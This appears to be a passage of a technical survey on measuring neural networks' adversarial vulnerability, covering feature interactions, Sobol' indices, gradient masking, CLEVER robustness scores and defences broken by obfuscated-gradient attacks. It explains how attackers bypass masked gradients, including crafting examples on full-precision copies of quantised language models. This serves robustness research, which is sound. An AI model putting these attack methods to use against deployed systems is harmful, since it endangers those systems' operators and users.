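One-at-a-time testing changes a feature, records the output, and restores the feature before changing the next. This finite-perturbation measure detects saturation and thresholds in individual features, but it cannot detect interactions from a fixed starting point. Both functions in the table are linear in each feature separately, so the single-feature results match the gradient's predictions exactly at any perturbation size. Both methods therefore give the same wrong estimate of how the output changes when the features change together.

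Measures that miss interactions between features can also rank models in the wrong order. At (0, 0), the gradient and single-feature tests both show an effect for A = 0.3(x₁ + x₂) and none for B = x₁x₂, whatever the ℓ∞ budget ε. But when both features change together, the largest change in output is 0.6ε for A and ε² for B, so B is more vulnerable once ε exceeds 0.6.

Ranking features by their individual effects can also miss the pair with the largest joint effect. For f = 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + x₃x₄ at the origin, raising one feature at a time by 1 changes f by 0.3 for x₁, 0.2 for x₂, and 0 for x₃ and x₄. Raising x₁ and x₂ together changes f by 0.5, but raising x₃ and x₄ together changes it by 1.

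Applied studies that rank features often test one feature at a time, and some acknowledge this limitation. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026) built their reference rankings of power-grid inputs this way in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* and list coordinated perturbations as future work. Wang and Liu (2025) warn in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* that their ranking may not hold when an attacker changes several features together.

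Testing every combination is possible only for a handful of features, because k features have 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets. That is 1,023 subsets for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100. Stopping at pairs leaves only 4,950 pairs to test for 100 features, but it can miss effects that require changing three or more features together. For example, the function x₁x₂x₃ has zero gradient and zero Hessian at the origin, and changing one or two features from there has no effect, but raising all three by 1 increases the function by 1.

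Attacks such as PGD avoid this enumeration by moving all features at once. If PGD starts at (0, 0) on x₁x₂, the gradient is zero and it stays there. From (0.1, 0.2), where the gradient is (0.2, 0.1), it increases both features until it reaches the edge of the budget. This is one reason to use random starting points. The evaluator can measure the joint change from a successful attack, but cannot tell from the attack which interactions produced it.

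### Finite change indices and Sobol' indices

Sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to study computer simulations, has its own measures for the same problem. The decision scientist Emanuele Borgonovo turned the decomposition above into finite change sensitivity indices. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020) restates these indices, extends them to outputs that are whole curves, and applies them to climate economy models. The first-order index of a feature is its single effect φᵢ. The total index adds up the effects of every group that contains the feature, and the interaction index is the total index minus the first-order index. Dividing an index by the full realised change gives the fraction of the change that the index accounts for.

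The total index looks expensive, since a feature belongs to half of all subsets. But all the effects that do not involve feature i add up to the change made by moving everything except i, so

total index of i = Δ(all features) − Δ(all features except i).

An evaluator can therefore get the first-order and total indices of all k features from about 2k evaluations. One set moves a single feature away from the starting point, and the other moves a single feature back from the end point. For x₁x₂ going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, so the total indices reveal the interaction. A total index can still understate a feature's influence when its effects cancel. In the second row of the table, each feature has a single effect of −1 and shares a pair effect of 1, so its total index is 0.

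Finite change indices describe one start and one end. Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', describe a whole range of inputs. They treat the features as random and independent of one another, and ask how much of the output's variance comes from each feature or group. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var[E(f | xᵢ)] / Var(f),

the share of variance explained by xᵢ after averaging over all the other features. The pair index follows the same inclusion and exclusion as before: take the variance explained by xᵢ and xⱼ together, subtract what each explains alone, and divide by Var(f). The indices of all groups are non-negative and add up to 1, so they cannot cancel. The total index Tᵢ is the sum over all groups that contain i. A large gap between Sᵢ and Tᵢ indicates strong interactions, as *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains. Because there are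 2ᵈ − 1 indices for d features, practitioners rarely estimate any group larger than a pair, according to *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012).

The strength of an interaction depends on the range the evaluator chooses. If x₁ and x₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, the product x₁x₂ has first-order indices of 0 and a pair index of 1. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, each first-order index is 3/7 and the pair index is 1/7. The first-order indices are larger in the narrower range because raising one feature there nearly always raises the output.

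Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, use a result by the statistician Michiel Jansen that gives the total index from one-at-a-time changes:

Tᵢ = E[(f(x with xᵢ redrawn) − f(x))²] / (2 Var(f)).

Single changes miss interactions when the starting point is fixed, but here the starting point x is random, so the features also vary jointly. For example, changing x₁ has no effect on x₁x₂ at (0, 0), but it does at (0, 0.5). Testing one feature at a time is therefore much more informative when an evaluator repeats it from many inputs, although it still measures an average rather than the worst case.

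### Averaged gradients as an upper bound

Sobol' and the engineer Sergei Kucherenko proposed a cheaper measure in 2009, which replaces finite changes by derivatives. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure of feature i is the average squared partial derivative over the input distribution,

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

It bounds the total index from above:

Tᵢ ≤ Cᵢνᵢ / Var(f).

The bound requires the features to be independent, and f and its partial derivative to have finite mean squares. The distribution of xᵢ must also satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that for any function h of xᵢ with mean zero, the average of h² is at most a constant Cᵢ times the average of the squared slope of h. Cᵢ depends only on the distribution, and is 1 for a standard normal variable and L²/π² for a uniform variable on an interval of length L.

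*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a more general version. If we hold every feature except xᵢ fixed and subtract from f its average over xᵢ, the remainder has mean zero and its slope is still ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the Poincaré inequality applies to it. Averaging both sides over the other features gives Tᵢ Var(f) ≤ Cᵢνᵢ, where Tᵢ Var(f) is the part of the variance that involves xᵢ.

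The bound can equal the true total index. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) shows this for the sum of two independent standard normal variables, where νᵢ is 1 and the variance is 2, so the bound and the index are both ½. The paper recommends the bound for screening features with little computation. If νᵢ is small enough, the feature's total effect, including interactions, must be small, so an engineer can drop the feature from further study.

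A large νᵢ does not guarantee a large effect, so the bound does not preserve order. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let

f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(10πx₂).

The sine term has steep slopes but small swings.

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared derivative νᵢ | 1 | 4.93 |
| Upper bound on the total index | 1.15 | 5.66 |
| True total index | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Ranking by derivatives places x₂ well above x₁, although x₁ accounts for almost all the variance. Both bounds also exceed 1, the largest value a total index can take, so they are uninformative here. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) notes that derivative-based bounds can be too high, especially for interactions. Researchers are still refining the inequalities, as in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026).

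A gradient norm at a single input does not give even this one-sided guarantee. For example, the gradient of x₁x₂ is zero at the origin, but each feature has a total index of 1 when both are uniform between −1 and 1. The inequality holds only because νᵢ averages the squared derivative over the whole range.

### Interactions in trained networks

The mean dimension is the average size of the interacting groups, with each group weighted by its Sobol' index. It equals the sum of the total indices. An additive function has mean dimension 1, and a pure interaction among d features has mean dimension d, according to *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020), which applies the measure to a digit classifier with 784 input pixels.

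Hahn and colleagues estimated the mean dimension for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using the cross-entropy loss as the output. To reduce the correlation between neighbouring pixels, they expressed each image as a combination of uncorrelated patterns and replaced the weight of one pattern at a time with its value from another image. The mean dimension was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small early network, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. These values are small compared with the 3,072 inputs but well above 1, so an additive description would miss substantial interactions between features. The mean dimension rose during training and then levelled off. In the ResNet family, it also rose with depth up to about 50 layers and then changed little.

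Much of this interaction may come from the loss rather than the class scores. In a layer-by-layer analysis of LeNet-5 with ReLU activations, the average mean dimension was 0.89 for the class scores (the final layer's outputs) and 2.69 for the loss computed from them. An evaluator might therefore find weaker interactions in a margin than in the loss. But the mean dimension of a function with independent inputs cannot be less than 1, so sampling error or remaining dependence between the inputs must have distorted the 0.89, and perhaps the other figures too.

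Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which measures interactions between features for a single prediction. It takes a weighted average of the off-diagonal second derivatives between a neutral baseline and the input, then multiplies by the changes in both features. For ReLU networks, the method first replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", the language model DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". For the same sentence, a simpler network that had mostly learned negative interactions predicted a negative review with 97.6% confidence.

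Methods differ in how much of a change they attribute to an interaction. When the inputs to x₁x₂ change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises by 1. Inclusion and exclusion assigns all of this increase to the pair, while Integrated Hessians assigns ½ to the pair and ¼ to each feature alone. The Shapley value, a popular score that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, gives ½ to each feature and nothing to the pair. It also gives ½ to each feature of x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for the same change, so it cannot distinguish a function that needs both features from one that needs only one of them. Shapley interaction indices, which *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes as the largest group of local methods, extend the Shapley value to pairs and larger groups of features.

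Recent studies of language models have measured interactions by hiding words and recording the output. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although it comes from their combination. SPEX writes the output as a sum of contributions from groups of words and searches for the few that matter. Most of the important groups had fewer than five members, and including them reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods did on long inputs.

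*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this structure to find the features whose removal changes the output most. Removing features chosen with interactions in mind changed the output over 20% more than removing the same number chosen by single-feature scores. About 200 groups were enough to describe an output. The search also remained feasible. For a 256-word review, the largest setting tested uses 16,384 masked copies out of 2²⁵⁶ possible ones. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for much larger ones.

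Butler and colleagues also found that important interactions are mostly hierarchical. On 20 samples from each of two tasks, when a group ranked among the strongest, over 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one member did too. This hierarchy helps a search that masks many words at random, but it does not guarantee that removing single words from an intact sentence would find the members of most groups, because the measured strengths are averages over random maskings. For example, the function x₁x₂ has single and pair terms of equal size when averaged this way, although changing either variable alone from (0, 0) has no effect.

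Interactions are sometimes weak. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) measured interactions between all six pairs of inputs in a small network that predicts how much sunlight snow reflects. It used Friedman's H-statistic, whose square is roughly the share of a pair's variance due to interaction. The largest value was 0.18, or about 3% of that pair's variance, so testing one input at a time would describe that network well.

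Most of this evidence comes from large changes, such as deleting a word or swapping in a value from another image. Pair effects shrink with the square of the perturbation size, but their total can still be large under a small adversarial budget because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Suppose 1,000 features each have slope 1, every pair has an off-diagonal Hessian entry of 0.1, and an attacker raises all the features by 0.03. Each single effect is 0.03 and each pair effect is only 0.00009, but the single effects add up to 30 and the 499,500 pair effects add up to about 45. If the pair effects had random signs, they would mostly cancel, with a typical sum of about 0.06. Whether interactions matter under a small budget therefore depends on whether an attacker can find a direction in which the pair effects add up instead of cancelling.

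## When does a small gradient norm hide a vulnerable model?

Curvature and interactions make the gradient a poor guide to large perturbations, although it still describes very small ones correctly. In some networks the gradient is almost useless to an attacker, yet perturbations well within the budget still change the decision. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses the term gradient masking for any defence that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless, whether because it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction. A developer can cause masking without intending or knowing it. Masking leaves the model vulnerable, whereas in ordinary saturation the output actually stops changing.

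### A staircase in front of the network

Goodfellow's example starts with an undefended network g and rounds every pixel before it reaches g. For a pixel x between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to the next whole number. Its graph is a staircase of 255 steps. From a distance it looks like the straight line h(x) = x, but each step is flat, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. By the chain rule, the gradient of g(h(x)) is then also zero almost everywhere, however steep g is.

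The rounding barely affects the network's behaviour. An ordinary digital photograph stores each colour value as a multiple of 1/255, and h leaves those values unchanged. The networks with and without rounding therefore give the same output on every such photograph, including adversarial ones. For the linear function with weights (3, −1, 2) and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the largest change in output is 6 × 8/255, about 0.19, with or without rounding, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 6 without rounding and 0 with it.

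The example still works when Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function continuous and its slope finite. If the ramps take up a fraction r of the staircase, the slope is 1/r on a ramp and 0 elsewhere, so the average slope is still 1. But an evaluator who samples gradients at random will almost never land on a ramp. With r = 10⁻⁹, a thousand random versions of a CIFAR-10 image contain about three million pixel values, and the chance that any of them lies on a ramp is about 0.3%.

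Masking also makes finite-perturbation scores less reliable if the evaluator finds the perturbations by following gradients. FGSM does not move the input, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. PGD stays where it starts, and a random restart only puts it on another flat step. The measured change is then close to zero and the robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy, so PGD and the gradient norm both make the model look robust when it is not. Masking makes a damaging δ harder to find, but it does not alter the change that a given δ causes. A perturbation computed on g without the rounding, or found by random search, still has its full effect.

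Deployed networks can contain such staircases. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes masking in heavily quantised networks, which use coarsely rounded numbers to save memory and computation. Standard gradient attacks fail on these networks because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, but attackers can build adversarial examples on a full-precision copy and use them on the quantised network.

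### How CLEVER estimates a safe radius

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed a robustness score, CLEVER, not to depend on any particular attack. It combines the margin with gradient norms from the region around the input.

Let m be the margin over one rival class at x, and let L be the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient anywhere within a distance R of x. By the path identity, a perturbation within that region lowers the margin by at most L‖δ‖. The rival cannot overtake while this is less than m, which makes the guaranteed safe radius

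min(m/L, R).

With several rivals, the safe radius is the smallest one.

Suppose the margin is 0.6 − B(t), with B(t) = t + 10t² as before. The decision flips at t = 0.2, whereas extrapolating from the starting slope gives 0.6. The steepest slope within R = 0.2 is 5, so the guaranteed radius is 0.6/5 = 0.12, a correct but conservative bound on the true distance of 0.2.

Finding L exactly is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes the gradient norm at many random points in the region, keeps the largest value from each batch, and fits a distribution with an upper limit to these maxima. That limit is the estimate of L. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the scores aligned well with the sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks found.

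The guarantee holds only for the true L, however, and Goodfellow objects that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. On the staircase every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated L is zero, m/L is infinite and CLEVER returns R, the largest radius it can report. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, but it also fails on the version of the staircase with ramps, which has no jumps. Goodfellow adds that rounding errors can cause the same failure, such as when S-shaped units saturate so far that their gradient rounds to zero. The score doesn't show when this has happened, so a high score can come from either a robust network or one whose gradients are masked.

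CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) with two changes. Second-order CLEVER uses the gradient norm b at x itself and the largest curvature a within the region, which gives the safe radius

(−b + √(b² + 2am)) / a,

again capped at R. Under an ℓ2 budget this is the same formula as the quadratic estimate of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, except that a is the largest curvature in the whole region and not just at x. The curvature of B is the same everywhere, so here too the formula gives exactly 0.2.

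On a small network with tanh activations, neither version of CLEVER was consistently tighter. Against the strongest rival class, the second-order version had an average score of 0.026 and the original 0.024. Against a random class, the second-order version averaged 0.036 and the original 0.049. All the scores were conservative, since an attack needed an average perturbation of 0.101 to reach the strongest rival class and 0.264 to reach a random one. Second-order CLEVER does not help with the staircase, whose second derivatives are also zero almost everywhere.

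The other change does help. It keeps the rounding when the network runs but treats it as h(x) = x in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a DenseNet-121. Against the strongest rival class, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 when it rounded colours to 3 bits, and 0.115 when it compressed the images as JPEGs. Neither transformation made the network look more robust than it was.

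Weng and colleagues consider Goodfellow's concerns resolved. That seems right for the staircase, but not for his point about silent failure. Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows about the rounding could remove it and get a reasonable score. Using a differentiable substitute requires the same knowledge, and if the masking comes from training, there may be no single operation to replace. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER samples gradients away from x and uses raw scores instead of probabilities, and both choices make some other kinds of masking less likely.

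### Multiplying the scores by a constant

The norm of the loss gradient can become tiny without any rounding. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the correct class. Differentiating it gives

‖∇ℓ‖ = ‖∇m‖ / (1 + eᵐ).

Multiplying both scores by 10 also multiplies the margin m and its gradient ∇m by 10. No decision changes, so the network is as vulnerable as before, but the norm of the loss gradient can rise or fall sharply. Both inputs in the table have a margin gradient of norm 1 before the scaling.

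| Quantity | Margin 2 | Margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-gradient norm, original scores | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Loss-gradient norm, scores × 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 |
| Margin ÷ margin-gradient norm, original scores | 2 | 0.1 |
| Margin ÷ margin-gradient norm, scores × 10 | 2 | 0.1 |

The numerator grows in proportion to the scale, while the denominator grows exponentially. The norm therefore rises until the scaled margin reaches about 1.28, then falls sharply. At a margin of 2, the original network is already past that point. At a margin of 0.1, the scaled margin is only 1, so the norm has not yet peaked.

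Judged by its gradient norm on the confident input alone, the rescaled copy looks about six million times less vulnerable than the original network. Averaged over both inputs, the norm is 0.30 for the original and 1.34 for the copy, so the copy looks more than four times as vulnerable. The ranking depends on how many of the test inputs have small margins.

FGSM and the ℓ∞ version of PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so rescaling does not affect them until the computer runs out of precision. At a margin of 20, the correct class has a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. Software that computes the gradient from that probability can return exactly zero, which stops the attack. Defensive distillation, an early defence, made gradients vanish similarly, and attackers bypassed it by using the raw scores.

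### Dividing the margin by its gradient norm

The ratio m/‖∇m‖ doesn't depend on scale because the constant multiplies both m and ‖∇m‖ and cancels. The ratio is the exact flipping distance for a linear classifier and a first-order estimate of it for other networks, again with the gradient measured in the dual norm. CLEVER uses the same ratio, but with the largest gradient norm in the region instead of the one at x.

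The ratio still assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant up to the decision boundary, which is why it failed in the curved example. It can also mislead an evaluator who checks only the highest-scoring rival class. For example, one rival's score might be 2 below the predicted class's, with a margin gradient of norm 1, while another's is 3 below, with a norm of 3. The estimated distances are then 2 and 1, so the boundary with the lower-scoring rival is estimated to be closer.

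The cancellation works only for raw scores. For two classes with margin 2, the difference between the predicted probabilities is 0.76 and its gradient norm is 0.21, so the ratio is 3.6 when computed from probabilities, compared with 2 from raw scores. Multiplying the scores by 10 increases the probability-based ratio to about 24 million. The ratio also fails on the staircase, where a zero gradient makes it infinite.

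### Defences that relied on masking

Masking was common among the defences of the late 2010s. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means masking caused by the defence's design. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, others added randomness so that each gradient was a noisy sample, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

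Athalye and colleagues had a remedy for each cause. Where a derivative was missing, they used the derivative of a similar smooth function on the backward pass, a technique later adopted for CLEVER. They handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and rewrote the input in different variables to avoid differentiating through the long chains. Tested individually within the budgets of the original papers, six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh to 55%. The other two defences, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, were both forms of adversarial training and kept 47% and 15%.

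Adversarial training can also produce masking. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh trained a handwritten-digit classifier against gradient-based ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks at the same time. It resisted the ℓ∞ attacks and seemed to resist the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

Tramèr and Boneh link this to how easy it is to resist ℓ∞ attacks on these images, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A simple defence is a filter that sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel over the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixels from black to white, but the filter is flat around black, so the gradient does not reveal that this would work. The threshold therefore provides real robustness against the ℓ∞ attacker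 but only masks the gradient from the other two.

Researchers still encounter gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a gradient-free attack revealed it in one type of classifier, while PGD was the stronger attack on the others. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports obfuscated gradients in the model it proposes, so it scores the model by its lowest accuracy under any of several attacks, including a gradient-free one.

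### Masking with large gradients

A masked network does not always have small gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data. This training limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. Earlier work had suggested that some settings of this training also made networks more robust.

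Boenisch and colleagues trained small private and non-private networks on handwritten digits. On one private network, trained with a high clipping limit and a lot of noise, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, whereas it did reach 100% on the non-private version. The private network therefore looked more robust under PGD. But an attack by Carlini and Wagner that works on the raw scores flipped all of the private network's decisions with ℓ2 perturbations of 0.29, compared with 1.20 for the non-private network. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, succeeded on 98.3% of inputs within a distance of 1 on the private network, compared with 19.1% on the non-private one.

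At one internal layer, the gradients ranged from about −200 to 200 in the private networks and from −10 to 10 in the non-private one. The private networks also had more gradients of exactly zero. These internal gradients do not give the norm of the input gradient, but they are consistent with most directions looking flat and a few looking extremely steep. A check for small norms could easily miss this pattern.

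With settings chosen to provoke masking, the Carlini–Wagner attack also became unreliable. It needed perturbations of 1.82 to flip every decision of one private network, which made that network look more robust than the non-private one. But the Boundary Attack succeeded against the same network on 82.7% of inputs within a distance of 1. The Boundary Attack was weak on the non-private network, so how the two networks compare remains unclear. On the other architecture, PGD showed no plateau, so the effect depends on the architecture as well as the privacy settings.

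### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the collapse of robustness under single-step training. They trained networks on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Start of the FGSM step in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
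|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failures, every training perturbation lay on the edge of the budget. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to this restricted set. A random start with a moderate step also produces perturbations inside the budget, so the network trains on those too.

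For example, suppose the loss rises by 400t(0.1 − t) along the FGSM direction, and the budget is 0.1. The slope at the start is 40, so the linear estimate of the rise over the full budget is 4. The FGSM step goes straight to t = 0.1, where the rise is 0. An attack with smaller steps finds the largest rise, which is 1 at t = 0.05. The gradient norm therefore overstates the vulnerability, and the one-step attack misses it.

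The change can be abrupt. In a training run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD collapsed at around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped. Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have seen an improvement just as the network lost its robustness. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, in which the gradient at the original image no longer points towards useful adversarial examples.

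Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed GradAlign as a remedy in 2020. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), GradAlign trains the network to have similar loss gradients at clean and adversarial inputs, which makes a single step more reliable. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to test how well newer methods avoid the collapse.

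### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, report that networks trained with reinforcement learning were much more robust than those trained with supervised learning. In supervised learning, the network learns from the correct label of each image. In their reinforcement learning, it guesses a class, partly at random, and receives a reward if the guess is right. They also trained versions of both networks on FGSM examples. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

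| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| Examples made on the supervised network, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | – | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| AutoAttack, last figure reported | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

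Without adversarial training, almost all of the gain disappears once the attack changes. Perturbations made on the supervised network cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29% at the same ℓ2 budget of 7.0, so damaging perturbations exist and PGD failed to find them. Zou and colleagues reach the same conclusion. During the attack, successive gradients on the supervised network pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained network, the cosine was low or even negative, at about −0.2, so the steps partly cancelled out.

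Comparing the budgets strengthens the evidence that the ℓ2 attack was too weak. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 on 3,072 input values has an ℓ2 length of at most 16/255 × √3072, about 3.48, so an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 includes every such perturbation. The reinforcement-trained network kept 65.52% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at 3.5, but only 4.18% under ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255. Assuming both tests used the same trained network, its true robust accuracy is at most 4.18% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, and therefore also at 7.0. The 55.77% reported at 7.0 is thus at least 50 points too high. The ℓ2 attack was also too weak on the supervised network, which kept 14.26% under the same ℓ2 test and 0.29% under the ℓ∞ test.

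The gradient norm was less misleading here than the finite score. The norm of the loss gradient, averaged over CIFAR-10, was 2.16 for the supervised network and 1.95 for the reinforcement-trained one. This difference of about 10% is much closer to the small gaps under the better attacks than the elevenfold difference in accuracy under ℓ2 PGD is.

The combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training holds up better. On CIFAR-10 it leads its supervised counterpart by 13 points under ℓ∞ PGD, by 21 on the transferred examples and by 13 in the last AutoAttack figure. Zou and colleagues attribute that last figure to the gradient-free Square Attack alone, but their AutoAttack accuracies never rise from one attack to the next, which suggests that the figures are cumulative and the last one covers all the attacks. Either way, the lead does not seem to depend on PGD missing adversarial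 examples.

The supervised baseline is weak, however. It was trained with a budget of only 3/255 and kept 25% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. Wong and colleagues' best FGSM-trained network in the table above kept 46%, though it has a different architecture. Both adversarially trained networks also used TRADES, a training method that balances clean and robust accuracy. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that masking can inflate the measured robustness of TRADES networks under some settings.

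The lead nearly disappears on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the last AutoAttack figure was 15.14% with reinforcement learning and 13.95% without it, but reinforcement learning did worse under one of the PGD variants in the bundle (17.95% against 19.02%). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the last figures were 8.94% with reinforcement learning and 8.08% without it, and reinforcement learning lowered clean accuracy from 58.00% to 45.92%. The gain from reinforcement learning alone is therefore mostly masking, while the gain from combining it with adversarial training looks real on CIFAR-10 but is unproven elsewhere.

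## Which measure ranks whole models correctly?

An evaluator compares whole models by averaging each model's score over many inputs. Average gradient norms have ranked models almost perfectly in some experiments and only slightly better than chance in others. The results depend mainly on how much the models differ and how large the perturbation budget is.

### One architecture and a very small budget

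Gradient norms ranked models best in an experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who trained many versions of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They penalized the size of the gradients in some versions and trained others on single-step or PGD adversarial examples, using each method at several strengths. When they plotted vulnerability under PGD against the average norm of the loss gradient, the networks fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method, so the gradient norm ranked them nearly perfectly.

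The choice of norm hardly affected the ranking either, because the average ℓ1 norm was almost exactly proportional to the average ℓ2 norm across these networks. But the ratio between them changes with the number of input values, so the two norms may rank networks differently when those networks take images of different sizes.

The budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is roughly a sixth of the 8/255 that most CIFAR-10 evaluations use. The bound on the linearisation error grows with the square of the budget, so the error relative to the prediction could be about six times larger at 8/255.

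The networks were also similar in more than architecture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that training on small adversarial perturbations is, to first order, the same as penalising the gradient norm, so their networks probably differed mainly in how much training had shrunk their gradients. Networks that differed mainly in curvature would be a harder test.

A second experiment varied the image size. In a single linear unit with d inputs, the usual random starting weights have a typical size of 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the unit's output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for many deep networks before training. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which multiplies √d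 by up to 8. Gradient norms and vulnerability both rose with √d, though strong adversarial training weakened the effect. The gradient norm therefore tracked vulnerability across image sizes too, but for an even smaller attack budget, 0.08% of the pixel range.

### Six ImageNet models

The gradient norm still separates robust models from fragile ones at more common perturbation budgets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, MIT researchers measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for six publicly available models. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of an image transformer. The AutoAttack budget is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

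| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 76.35% | 0.00% | 3,013 |
| Swin-B | Normal | 84.84% | 0.00% | 3,892 |
| Swin-L | Normal | 86.13% | 0.00% | 2,408 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.4 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 |

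Twelve of the fifteen pairs of models differ in robust accuracy, and in all twelve the model with the smaller gradient norm is more robust. But nine of those pairs compare a normally trained model with an adversarially trained one, and their gradient norms differ by a factor of at least 42, so any reasonable measure should rank these pairs correctly. The other three pairs compare two adversarially trained models, and clean accuracy alone would rank those in the same order.

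The three normally trained models have clearly different gradient norms but all score 0% under AutoAttack, so their AutoAttack accuracy at this budget cannot be used to test the gradient-norm ranking. Lowering the budget may not help much, since another normally trained Swin-B already scored 0% at 1/255. Ten-step PGD gives three different accuracies, and the highest, 2.77%, belongs to Swin-B, which has the largest gradient norm. But AutoAttack breaks those remaining images too, so the difference in PGD accuracy reflects where PGD failed and is weak evidence about robustness.

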